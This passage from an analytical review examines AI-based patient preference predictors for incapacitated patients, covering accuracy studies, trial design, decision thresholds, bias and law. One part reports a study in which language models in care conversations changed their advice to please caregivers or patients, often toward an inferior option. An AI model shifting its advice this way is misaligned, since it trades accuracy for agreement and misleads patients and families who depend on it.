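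Funer and Hempeler accept that technology will not remove the taboo around death or reach everyone, and that predictors could still be useful for patients who leave no instructions. Many of these patients will be like S, who was 26 and healthy and had little reason to visit a website about dying.

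## What tests of machine-learning and language-model predictors have shown

Until 2025, the evidence on whether predictors work came from tests of simple rules about what most patients want. Researchers have since tested machine-learning models on survey answers and language models on people's stated choices.

### Predicting resuscitation choices from a survey

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, reported the first test of a machine-learning predictor. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

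The team trained three models for different situations. One used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and a "personalised" model added richer information about the person's own preferences. To measure accuracy, the researchers used fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four of them and predicted the answers of the fifth, then repeated this for each group. A model therefore could not score well by memorising the answers of the people it was tested on.

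The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. This comparison is the most useful result, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The researchers also say that the models did at least as well as surrogates usually do in other studies, but this comparison is less informative because those studies used different scenarios, some much harder to predict than others.

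How good 70.6 per cent accuracy is depends on the base rate. If 55 per cent of the participants wanted CPR, always predicting yes would be right 55 per cent of the time, and the best model would improve on that by almost 16 percentage points. If 68 per cent wanted it, the improvement would be less than 3 points, and with 1,811 people the margin of error is about 2 points either way. The model's advantage over the partners does not show that it learned much about individuals, because surrogates sometimes do worse than the base rate, as they did in Bryant's stroke scenarios.

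For the P4, the difference between the three models matters more than the best score. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race for Px", in which researchers propose ever more personalised predictors on the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI will improve accuracy. A score of 60 per cent for the demographic model would have made a strong case for personal data, whereas at 69 per cent the extra information would hardly have been worth collecting.

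Earp and colleagues call the Swiss model "P4-like" and treat its results as encouraging. But the model was trained on how other people's characteristics relate to their preferences, and the personal information only added more characteristics. It is closer to the population predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed, and its results do not show that a language model could infer someone's wishes from their emails.

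The model also predicts only a general yes or no to CPR, but someone might want it after a heart attack at 65 and not with advanced dementia. People may also base their answers on false beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed answers from 1,469 adults aged 58 and over in the same Swiss survey, and found that those who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. If a man wants CPR only because he thinks most people survive it, a model that predicts yes will count as correct, even though acting on its prediction would give him a treatment he would refuse if he knew the real odds.

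Hospital records may not show what patients would have wanted. On a BMJ blog, a member of a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists describes the group's plan to build a resuscitation predictor with a university hospital. Each patient's record included a code status, the instruction about whether to attempt resuscitation. The group soon found that they did not know whether to train the model to predict that status or the one the patient would have wanted. The recorded status is easy to find, but a model that learned to predict it perfectly would repeat any mistakes that doctors or relatives had made.

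### Learning from a person's earlier choices

Other researchers have given language models some of a person's treatment choices and asked them to predict the rest. Cheng tested GPT-4 using data from a discrete choice experiment with cancer survivors. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. The researchers used the real patients' answers to generate 50 synthetic patients, who each answered 48 questions. GPT-4 saw 28 of each synthetic patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

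GPT-4 was right 70.5 per cent of the time when every patient's sample contained the same questions, and 69.9 per cent when the researchers chose the questions at random. It did better when the two treatments differed more noticeably. With five sample questions, it did hardly better than chance. Its accuracy began to level off after ten, at 64 per cent, but must have risen further, since 28 questions gave about 70 per cent. A patient might need only a few minutes to answer ten questions.

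The 2025 conference poster *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to describe an earlier version of the same test. It also used 50 synthetic patients and 48 questions, so it should not count as separate evidence.

Cheng and colleagues presented a larger test in May 2026, again on a poster. Each of 605 synthetic patients made six choices between two donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices from one, three or five of the others.

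| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | GPT-4's average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.5% | 75.6 |
| Three | 78.2% | about 79 |
| Five | 80.0% | about 79 |

GPT-4's predictions were 75.5 per cent accurate when it was shown one of a patient's choices between two kidneys, and 80 per cent accurate when it was shown five. A single choice reveals little about a patient, so most of the 75.5 per cent must come from what patients generally prefer, such as a kidney that works for longer. The other four choices added 4.5 percentage points, or about 27 correct predictions among the 605 patients. This gain is evidence that GPT-4 learned something about individuals, but much less than one might infer from its 80 per cent accuracy.

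The match between average confidence and average accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model is right more often when it is more confident, as a useful predictor must be. A model that reported a confidence of 79 for every patient would match its average accuracy perfectly, yet its confidence wouldn't help a family decide whether to trust the prediction about their own relative.

Synthetic patients may also be easier to predict than real ones. Cheng and colleagues created theirs with a mixed logit model, which gives each patient a set of weights. The value of a kidney to a patient is

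*V* = *b*₁ × (years of normal function) + *b*₂ × (years of poor function) + *b*₃ × (years of waiting),

and the probability of choosing kidney A over kidney B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*A − *V*B)). The weights differ between patients, but each patient's stay the same from one question to the next. A real patient might become tired, misread a question or decide halfway through that waiting matters more than she had thought.

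The formula also limits how accurate any predictor can be. If kidney A is worth 1 unit more than kidney B to a patient, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that she will choose A, rising to 88 per cent if the difference is 2 units. Assuming that the researchers generated choices with this randomness, even a predictor that knew her exact weights would be right only 73 or 88 per cent of the time on such questions. GPT-4's 80 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible score. Calculating how well the true weights would have predicted the same choices would show whether it is.

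*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared language models with a small neural network fitted to the same answers, and the network made much better use of a person's earlier decisions. The participants were deciding which of two other people should receive a kidney, not choosing their own treatment, so the result may not carry over. But it shows that a language model is not necessarily the best tool for using personal data that consist of structured answers.

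The same study found that language models underrepresent minority views. In 14 scenarios that varied the two patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependants, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority. Among eight language models, the proportion ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent, even though each model answered the full set of questions 60 times. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions often made the models' answers more like those of people in general, but this does not identify which patient holds an unusual view.

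GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might do better on all these tasks. In Park and colleagues' interview study, the figure comparable to the 70.5 and 80 per cent above is the 69.4 per cent of answers that matched, not the ratio of about 85 per cent, though the survey questions were not about medicine.

### Prototypes that people have tried

In the medical tests so far, participants never interacted with the predictor. By contrast, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in Singapore to train one as their proxy. Their system, ACPAgent, gave a language model (GPT-4o) each participant's valued activities, goals of care and ratings of how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. After each round, the researchers added the participant's latest answers and comments to the next prompt rather than fine-tuning the model.

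Participants decided whether they would want CPR in each of five scenarios. They recorded their own decision before they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and then said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7 per cent). NUS Medicine reports the same percentage for the early prototype of its P4 and lists this study among its references.

The 86.7 per cent figure overstates the agent's predictive accuracy. In nine of the 65 cases of agreement, the participant had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, and agreed only after reading its reasoning. The agent matched the participant's original decision in the other 56, or 74.7 per cent of all 75 cases. The published decisions also allow a comparison between the agent and someone who always gave the group's most common answer.

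| Scenario | Participants who wanted CPR | Most common answer correct | Agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, 1–2 years to live | 8 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Long-term dependence in a nursing home | 6 of 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Weeks to live, relatives in conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| All scenarios | 32 of 75 | 53 | 56 |

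Overall, the agent made only three more correct predictions than always choosing the most common answer would have. It did better in the two scenarios that divided the group most evenly and worse in the scenario with the bedbound patient, where it recommended CPR for five people who had refused it. With 15 participants, these differences may be due to chance, but if larger studies found the same pattern, it would support using personal data mainly where patients disagree. The comparison also slightly favours the most common answer, because nobody could have known in advance what that answer would be.

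From the second round onwards, the agent could also use what the participant had said in the previous round. It predicted 44 of the 60 decisions in those rounds correctly, compared with 43 if it had always predicted that people would repeat their last decision. There is little sign that the model's reasoning about people's values made its predictions much more accurate.

In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Choo, who led the team that built the agent, warns against treating the 86.7 per cent agreement as a measure of success. He says high agreement could mean that the system captured people's values, but also that participants deferred to a machine or that the model simply agreed with them. He adds that the scenarios were simplified, each session was a one-off, and the appearance of personalisation may have made people trust the agent more.

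In each of the nine changes of mind, the participant might have noticed a consideration she had missed, or she might have given way to a fluent argument. Choo worries that someone who borrows the system's words may also take on its position, and then be unable to tell which values were originally hers. An accuracy test can avoid this problem by counting only the decisions people make before they see the prediction, which Sim and colleagues did record.

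In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues released a preprint that compared a system called P4-DT more directly with surrogates. They tested it with 12 pairs, each made up of a person whose choices it would predict and a surrogate. The system was right 81.7 per cent of the time, surrogates 55.0 per cent, and surrogates with its help 61.7 per cent. Some of the researchers are proponents of the P4, which is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the test.

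These percentages fit 60 decisions, five for each pair, of which the system got 49 right, surrogates 33, and surrogates with help 37. Five decisions by one person provide less information than five by different people, because a system that gets one of a person's decisions wrong will often get others wrong too. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.2, the 60 decisions provide as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 33, independent ones. The margin of error is then roughly 13 percentage points for the system and 17 for the surrogates.

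The system probably is more accurate than surrogates, but the true gap could easily be as small as 10 percentage points or as large as 40. These surrogates were also much less accurate than the 68 per cent reported in the 2006 review, which makes the system look better by comparison. They may have faced harder questions, or these twelve may have done badly by chance.

The surrogates gained only four correct decisions from the system's help. Adopting its answer every time would have given them 49 correct decisions instead of 37. Even the small gain could be luck. If only four answers changed, and each change was as likely to be wrong as right, all four would be improvements one time in sixteen.

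One plausible reason is that surrogates trusted their own judgement more than the predictions. Most Swiss partners thought they knew each other's wishes well, and people that confident tend to assume a conflicting prediction is wrong. Surrogates also couldn't tell which predictions were right. A wife who knows that the system is sometimes wrong may accept its answer only when it confirms what she already thinks, which leaves her accuracy unchanged.

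This matters because nearly every proposal would use predictors to advise surrogates, who would still decide. A predictor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many patients would get the treatment they wanted. In this small study, surrogates achieved a quarter of the improvement available to them.

### Whether the patient's values change the answer

A predictor may mention a patient's values without giving them much weight. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models an oncology case and a cardiology case, both based on real medical notes. He added a statement of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life, or the opposite. He then asked each model for a recommendation and a rating of how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

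The models' responses referred to the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so for five of the eight kinds of statement. When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings of its recommendations averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

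A small shift may be appropriate, because a patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever she values. The study was a pilot that ran two cases once each, used the models' own ratings, and tested recommendations rather than predictions. Still, it gives a reason to doubt models' explanations. If a P4 told S's family that it had considered her love of independence, they could not assume that this had affected its answer. When Basu had GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before reasoning about the case, its recommendations became slightly less sensitive to them.

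The person asking may influence a language model's advice more than they should. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models in conversations about care in which the speaker was either a patient or a caregiver. By the fifth turn, models had switched their advice in 15.2 per cent of cases when caregivers expressed no preference, and in 44.7 per cent when caregivers favoured an inferior option. Patients had a nearly identical effect.

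These models were giving advice, not predicting a third person's wishes. But S's husband and parents would talk to a P4, and it might gradually come to agree with each of them.

### A decisive test

Earp and colleagues suggest keeping the usual method of asking competent people about imagined situations, but also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict a person's preferences from earlier data, compare the prediction with what the person says shortly before losing capacity, and ask again if the person recovers. People with early dementia or patients awaiting major heart surgery would be suitable, and their surrogates should take part too.

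The researchers would have to collect the personal data and fix the model before anyone answered the test questions. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the prompt until the score improved. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, refined their prompt after GPT-4 made predictions about the wrong questions. That correction was reasonable, but a final test needs patients whose data nobody used to develop the system.

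Researchers should state the prognosis clearly in the questions, check that participants have understood it, and include many situations on which people disagree. Every participant should answer the questions twice, a few weeks apart, because *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Researchers should report plain accuracy alongside the consistency of the patients' own answers.

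A P4 would need to beat several rivals on the same questions:

- the most common answer, taken from an earlier survey;
- a population model that uses age, religion and other characteristics;
- a simple model fitted to any questionnaire answers that the P4 receives;
- the patient's surrogate, working alone;
- a surrogate who has read relevant passages from the patient's messages, as Marchegiani proposes.

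A language-model predictor would also need to show that its predictions depend on the individual patient. Researchers could secretly give it messages from another patient of the same age, sex and background. If it was right 75 per cent of the time with the patient's own messages and 74 per cent with the other patient's, the patient's own messages would be adding almost nothing to its accuracy. Researchers should also have different people question it, including some who openly hope for a particular answer, and check whether the prediction changes.

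The researchers should report separately how often the P4 identified patients who wanted something unusual, because average accuracy could hide this result, which matters most to some families. They should also check whether its predicted probabilities match patients' choices. For example, when it gives an 80 per cent chance of refusal, about 80 per cent of patients should refuse.

A second stage would randomly assign surrogates to decide with or without the prediction. It would measure how often their final decisions matched the patient's wishes and how distressed they were. It would also record every answer they changed, including changes from right to wrong. The P4-DT result suggests that the results of this stage could be more disappointing than those of the first.

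Real emergencies would be a harder test. Researchers at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, plan to test models on real patients, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* They can check the predictions only with patients who recover. This would avoid relying on imagined illness, but patients who recover are not typical, since those who refused treatment and died would be missing. Survivors who are glad to be alive may also no longer remember how firmly they once said they would refuse treatment.

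A study comparing a P4 with surrogates would need many more participants than any test of a P4 so far. Suppose a P4 is right 75 per cent of the time and surrogates 70 per cent, and that in 35 per cent of cases exactly one of them is right. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,100 independent decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each patient made ten decisions, with the same correlation of 0.2, that number would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 3,100. The study would then need roughly 310 patients and their surrogates, about 26 times as many pairs as in the test of P4-DT.

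## When and how a prediction should enter a decision

If a predictor passed a large trial, hospitals would still have to decide who receives its predictions, which patients to use it for, and what to do when a relative disagrees with a prediction.

### The possible roles

Most proponents would treat a prediction as one piece of evidence among several. Earp and colleagues say that, at least at first, relatives with the legal authority to decide should determine how to use it. A daughter who clearly remembers her father's views could then set the prediction aside. But a fluent, confident answer might sway her more than it should. To guard against this, relatives could write down what they think the patient would choose, and why, before they see the prediction.

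A prediction could also settle a disagreement between relatives. If S's husband and parents agreed beforehand to accept one, they might avoid a court case. But the prediction would then decide the matter, and whoever lost would have good reason to question which of S's messages the model had used.

When a patient has no surrogate, the decision often falls to a doctor or a court-appointed guardian who has never met the patient. Earp and colleagues cite the view of Jardas and colleagues that predictors offer the most benefit in these cases, where there is also no relative to displace. But there may also be nobody to unlock the patient's phone, consent to the use of private messages or explain that an email was a joke. A population predictor needs much less information, and Earp and colleagues suggest using one when there is too little data or time for a P4.

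The most radical option is to replace relatives altogether, which Hubbard and Greenblum argue AI predictors should do if they are more accurate and less biased. In some support of this view, Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after hearing that surrogates often do not know what patients want. But a person can care most about accuracy and still want her family to make the decision after seeing a prediction. In the Washington survey, only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow a predictor over the family's objection. Excluding relatives would also remove the people most likely to notice that the hospital had entered incorrect information about the patient.

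Finally, people could choose a role for the predictor in an advance directive, as Shalowitz and colleagues suggested, though hospitals would still need a default for everyone without such a directive. People could also limit that role. For example, a woman could ask her doctors to consult a prediction only if her husband and parents disagreed, and never to stop tube feeding because of the prediction alone. An instruction like this is the best basis for giving a prediction real authority, because the patient herself would have granted it.

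### How accurate a predictor would have to be

Earp and colleagues set too low a standard in 2024 when they wrote that surrogates' accuracy seems to hover around chance, so a P4 would only have to be "somewhat more accurate" to be useful. Relatives are right 68 per cent of the time on average, so a P4 that was right 58 per cent of the time would be somewhat better than chance but clearly worse than relatives.

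Some critics think a small advantage over relatives would not be enough. According to Earp and colleagues, Ballantyne and Style object that the argument ignores the burdens of a P4, including data security, regulation, clinician training and the time people would spend helping to create a model of themselves. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who are more concerned with power, argue that a P4 should demonstrably outperform surrogates if hospitals use it to question surrogates' judgements or resolve disputes among them, as well as to stand in for absent surrogates.

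Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 no more accurate than relatives could still be worth having. It might answer faster, ease the family's burden, and draw on the patient's messages from the past few weeks, when the patient may not have been in touch with relatives. They expect companies to develop the underlying technology for other purposes, and each additional use to cost fairly little. They concede that the case is strongest if a P4 proves significantly more accurate than relatives, and would welcome a formal cost–benefit analysis.

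Small improvements in accuracy could matter because so many patients need someone to decide for them. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which 47.4 per cent of hospital patients aged 65 and over needed a surrogate's involvement 48 hours after admission. If a predictor were right two percentage points more often than relatives, following it every time over 100,000 decisions would give 2,000 more patients the treatment they wanted. If surrogates achieved only a quarter of that gain, as in the small test of P4-DT, 500 more would get it. Whether that justifies the expense depends on what else the money could buy, including help with advance directives.

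Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different uses in mind. The accuracy a predictor needs depends on what would happen without it.

| Use of the prediction | What it has to improve on |
|---|---|
| Advice to relatives | The decisions relatives make without it |
| Settling a dispute between relatives | The choice of whoever would otherwise prevail |
| Guide for a patient with no surrogate | The judgement of a doctor or guardian who does not know the patient |
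| Replacement for relatives | Relatives' decisions, by enough to justify excluding them |

Overall accuracy could be seriously misleading for a predictor used as a tie-breaker when families disagree. Suppose that 70 of 100 families agree about what the patient would want and 30 do not. If the predictor is right for 60 of the 70 patients whose families agree and for 15 of the other 30, its overall accuracy is 75 per cent, but it does no better than a coin toss in the disputed cases. Families probably agree most often about patients whose wishes are easy to predict, so researchers would need to test a tie-breaker on families that disagree.

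### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but giving someone an unwanted treatment and withholding one they wanted may not be equally bad. Suppose that wrongly withholding a treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it. If *p* is the probability that the patient wants the treatment, the expected harm of treating is 1 − *p* and the expected harm of withholding is 4*p*. Treating has the lower expected harm when 1 − *p* is less than 4*p*, or when *p* is above 20 per cent.

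If wrongly withholding a treatment is four times as harmful as wrongly giving it, doctors should treat patients who each have a 30 per cent chance of wanting it, even though each would probably have refused. Treating 100 such patients would wrong about 70 of them, for a total harm of 70. Treating none would wrong about 30, for a total harm of 120, because each of those mistakes counts four times.

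If wrongly withholding a treatment is *r* times as bad as wrongly giving it, the treatment should be given when the probability that the patient would want it is above 1 / (1 + *r*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the mistakes are equally bad, and about 67 per cent if wrongly giving the treatment is twice as bad. The family therefore needs to know the probability, so a predictor that gives only a yes or a no is not much use.

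A less accurate predictor can be the better one if its mistakes do less harm. Suppose wrongly withholding treatment is four times as harmful as wrongly giving it. In 100 cases, predictor A makes 25 mistakes, of which 15 would wrongly withhold treatment and 10 would wrongly give it. Predictor B makes 30 mistakes, 6 of the first kind and 24 of the second. A's mistakes do 15 × 4 + 10 = 70 units of harm, and B's do 6 × 4 + 24 = 48.

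Choosing the ratio is the difficult part. The majority in *Cruzan* thought a mistaken withdrawal worse because nobody can reverse it. For a week on a ventilator, four to one might be too low, since doctors can stop if the patient does not improve. For S, who could spend decades in a condition she might have hated, it might be far too high. Patients also differ about this, and under substituted judgment the ratio should reflect the patient's own view. If a patient has said that she would rather die too early than live too long in a nursing home, that could be more useful to her family than a prediction about any particular treatment.

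### When the prediction and the surrogate disagree

Suppose a predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that a patient would want treatment, but her surrogate says she would refuse it. Suppose also that surrogates are right 68 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient wants the treatment, and that their mistakes are independent of the predictor's.

If the predictor's probabilities are reliable, 700 of every 1,000 patients given a 70 per cent chance of wanting treatment would want it, and 300 would refuse. Surrogates who are right 68 per cent of the time would wrongly say no for 224 of the 700 and correctly say no for 204 of the 300. When a surrogate says no, the chance that the patient wants treatment is therefore about 52 per cent (224 of 428), so the two pieces of evidence almost cancel out. When the surrogate says yes, the chance rises to 83 per cent.

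An average surrogate's disagreement should therefore leave everyone uncertain, but some surrogates know more than average. Suppose the husband remembers a long conversation in which his wife turned down exactly this treatment, and suppose surrogates with such a memory are right 90 per cent of the time. Then 70 of the 700 patients who wanted treatment would have a surrogate who said no, as would 270 of the 300 who did not want it. The chance that she wants treatment would fall to 70 in 340, or about 21 per cent. Doctors should ask why a surrogate disagrees, because confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

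The assumption of independence often fails too. If a P4 has learned from the husband's own answers about his wife, his agreement with it adds little. A surrogate and a P4 might also rely on the same misleading email. In either case, two matching answers would be weaker evidence than the 83 per cent suggests.

If wrongly withholding treatment is four times as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors should treat in all of these cases, including the one with the remembered conversation, where 21 per cent is just above the 20 per cent threshold. Few people would accept that result for a patient who had clearly refused. Those who reject it may think that respecting what she said matters in itself, or that the ratio is wrong. Either way, a hospital needs to scrutinise the ratio as well as the predictor, because the ratio settled the decision.

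### Bias against minorities

In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) review 16 publications and report a recurring objection that predictors may reproduce or amplify existing biases in health data.

A predictor may have too little data on minority groups. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that some cultural and religious groups have different preferences about end-of-life treatment, and that their indicator could not account for this. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 50 members of a religious minority, and 60 per cent of those 50 say they would refuse a treatment. The margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the survey could not establish whether most people in the group would accept or refuse it. Poor predictions for a small minority would barely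 lower overall accuracy. If a predictor was right for 80 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of a minority that made up 5 per cent of patients, it would still be right 78.5 per cent of the time.

More data will not help if the data record unequal treatment. If doctors have offered intensive care less often to poor patients, a model trained on hospital records may predict that poor patients do not want it. Leaving income out of the data may not solve this, because a postcode or type of insurance can reveal much the same information.

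A P4 could reduce the problem by relying on what the patient wrote, but it would work best for people who write a lot, in a language the model handles well. Li and colleagues, who also responded to the 2024 proposal, argue that a P4 would need to be adapted to local languages and cultures outside the West. In China, for example, they would add knowledge specific to Chinese medicine and hospitals.

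Doctors and relatives also have biases, so a biased predictor might still be fairer than current practice. Developers should report accuracy separately for each large group of patients, and a predictor should give no answer when it has too little relevant data. Withholding predictions would prevent some mistakes, but the patients researchers know least about would then benefit less than others.

### The fear that hospitals would use it to save money

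Refolo and colleagues found that proponents list lower costs as a possible benefit, because a predictor could help hospitals avoid unnecessary treatment. Some surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care. In both cases hospitals save money by providing less treatment, and the difference is whether the patient would really have refused it.

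A hospital could save money without altering the predictor by raising the probability of wanting treatment at which doctors offer it from 20 to 50 per cent. The predictions and their measured accuracy would stay the same, but patients with a 30 or 40 per cent chance of wanting the treatment would no longer get it. A hospital could also consult the predictor only about expensive treatments, or report only its predictions of refusal.

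Even if an independent organisation ran the predictor, as Rid and Wendler propose, someone would have to check how hospitals use it. Hospitals could publish their thresholds for acting on a prediction, apply the same rules to cheap and expensive treatments, and tell the family about every prediction they obtain. A stricter rule would forbid doctors from withholding treatment because of a prediction if the family objects. That would give the most protection to families who distrust the hospital, but some patients would receive treatment they would have refused, because their relatives could not accept letting them die.

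### What weight the law could give a prediction

American surrogates do not normally need a court's approval, so in most states they could consider a prediction much as they might a friend's opinion. Its legal weight would matter mainly if someone challenged the decision. If S's parents went to court, a judge would probably want to know how researchers had tested the predictor and how often it was wrong, and the current evidence on both is weak.

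Under Missouri's rule in *Cruzan*, a population prediction would almost certainly fail, because even a 95 per cent chance of refusal would be based on evidence about other people. A P4 would fare slightly better, but it would often rely on casual remarks like Cruzan's. Neither could replace the specific instruction that Oklahoma reportedly requires before anyone withholds food and liquids. Shalowitz and colleagues noted that changing how decisions are made for incapacitated patients might require changing state laws.

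In England a prediction fits more easily into the law but would carry no special authority. The Mental Capacity Act requires decision-makers to consider a patient's beliefs and values, which already involves some prediction. They must pay particular attention to relevant written statements the patient made while competent, so a message that a P4 had found might count for more than the percentage the P4 produced. The Act also forbids judging someone's best interests merely by age or appearance, so a doctor could not rely on a population prediction that came mostly from the patient's age.

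Unlike an advance refusal, a prediction that the patient would have refused does not bind doctors in England. An advance decision drafted by a P4 could become binding if a competent person adopted it as her own. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she would have to sign it in front of a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She could not appoint the P4 as her attorney for health decisions, because English law requires a person in that role, but she could ask her attorney to consult the P4.

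Existing regulation covers some features of these tools but was not designed for them. US federal law exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it is meant for health professionals and they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A list of dated messages would be easier to review than a fine-tuned model. But most proposals would also give the prediction to relatives, and it is unclear whether an estimate of what someone wants is a medical recommendation. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services also issued a rule requiring hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Population predictors use such characteristics. Refolo and colleagues left the legal questions to a later study.

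### Why hospitals have not adopted predictors

In *Patient preference predictors revisited* (October 2025), Ferrario and colleagues wrote that no predictor had entered clinical use in the 18 years since the original proposal. They attribute this to a "substitutive design fallacy" rather than to the technical or ethical objections. The fallacy is to treat a predictor as a more sophisticated copy of an advance directive. Such a predictor produces a few general preferences and offers them in every situation, regardless of the type of ward, the time available or the relationships between the people deciding. Like a directive, it may therefore not fit the patient's circumstances.

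Their case study is neuro-intensive care, where patients with severe acute brain injuries often cannot take part in urgent decisions. A design for this setting could start from an earlier timeline by Goecking (2023), one of the paper's co-authors. It shows the decisions that depend on a patient's preferences after an aneurysmal subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain from a burst artery, and marks the points at which doctors need to hear from the patient or a surrogate. The timeline draws on medical guidelines and on interviews with patients, surrogates and clinicians.

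If a woman has such a bleed, doctors may have to decide within hours whether to drain fluid from her skull and seal the artery, when nobody can say how well she will recover. Three weeks later, they may have to decide whether to make an opening in her windpipe for longer-term ventilation. A prediction that she would not want to live with severe disability gives little guidance on the first day, because she may still recover well. It is much more relevant to the later decision if her prognosis is clearer by then. Staff would probably not have time to collect her emails and fine-tune a model before the first decision, but they might before the second.

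The criticism fits the Swiss model's general yes or no to resuscitation, but it is less fair to Rid and Wendler, who would have asked about detailed scenarios. Poor design also cannot be the whole explanation, because hospitals had no finished predictor to adopt for most of those 18 years. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on their prototype, and they said any first use should only support human decisions. The tests planned at Harborview in Seattle would be a step towards clinical use, but as a study rather than routine care.
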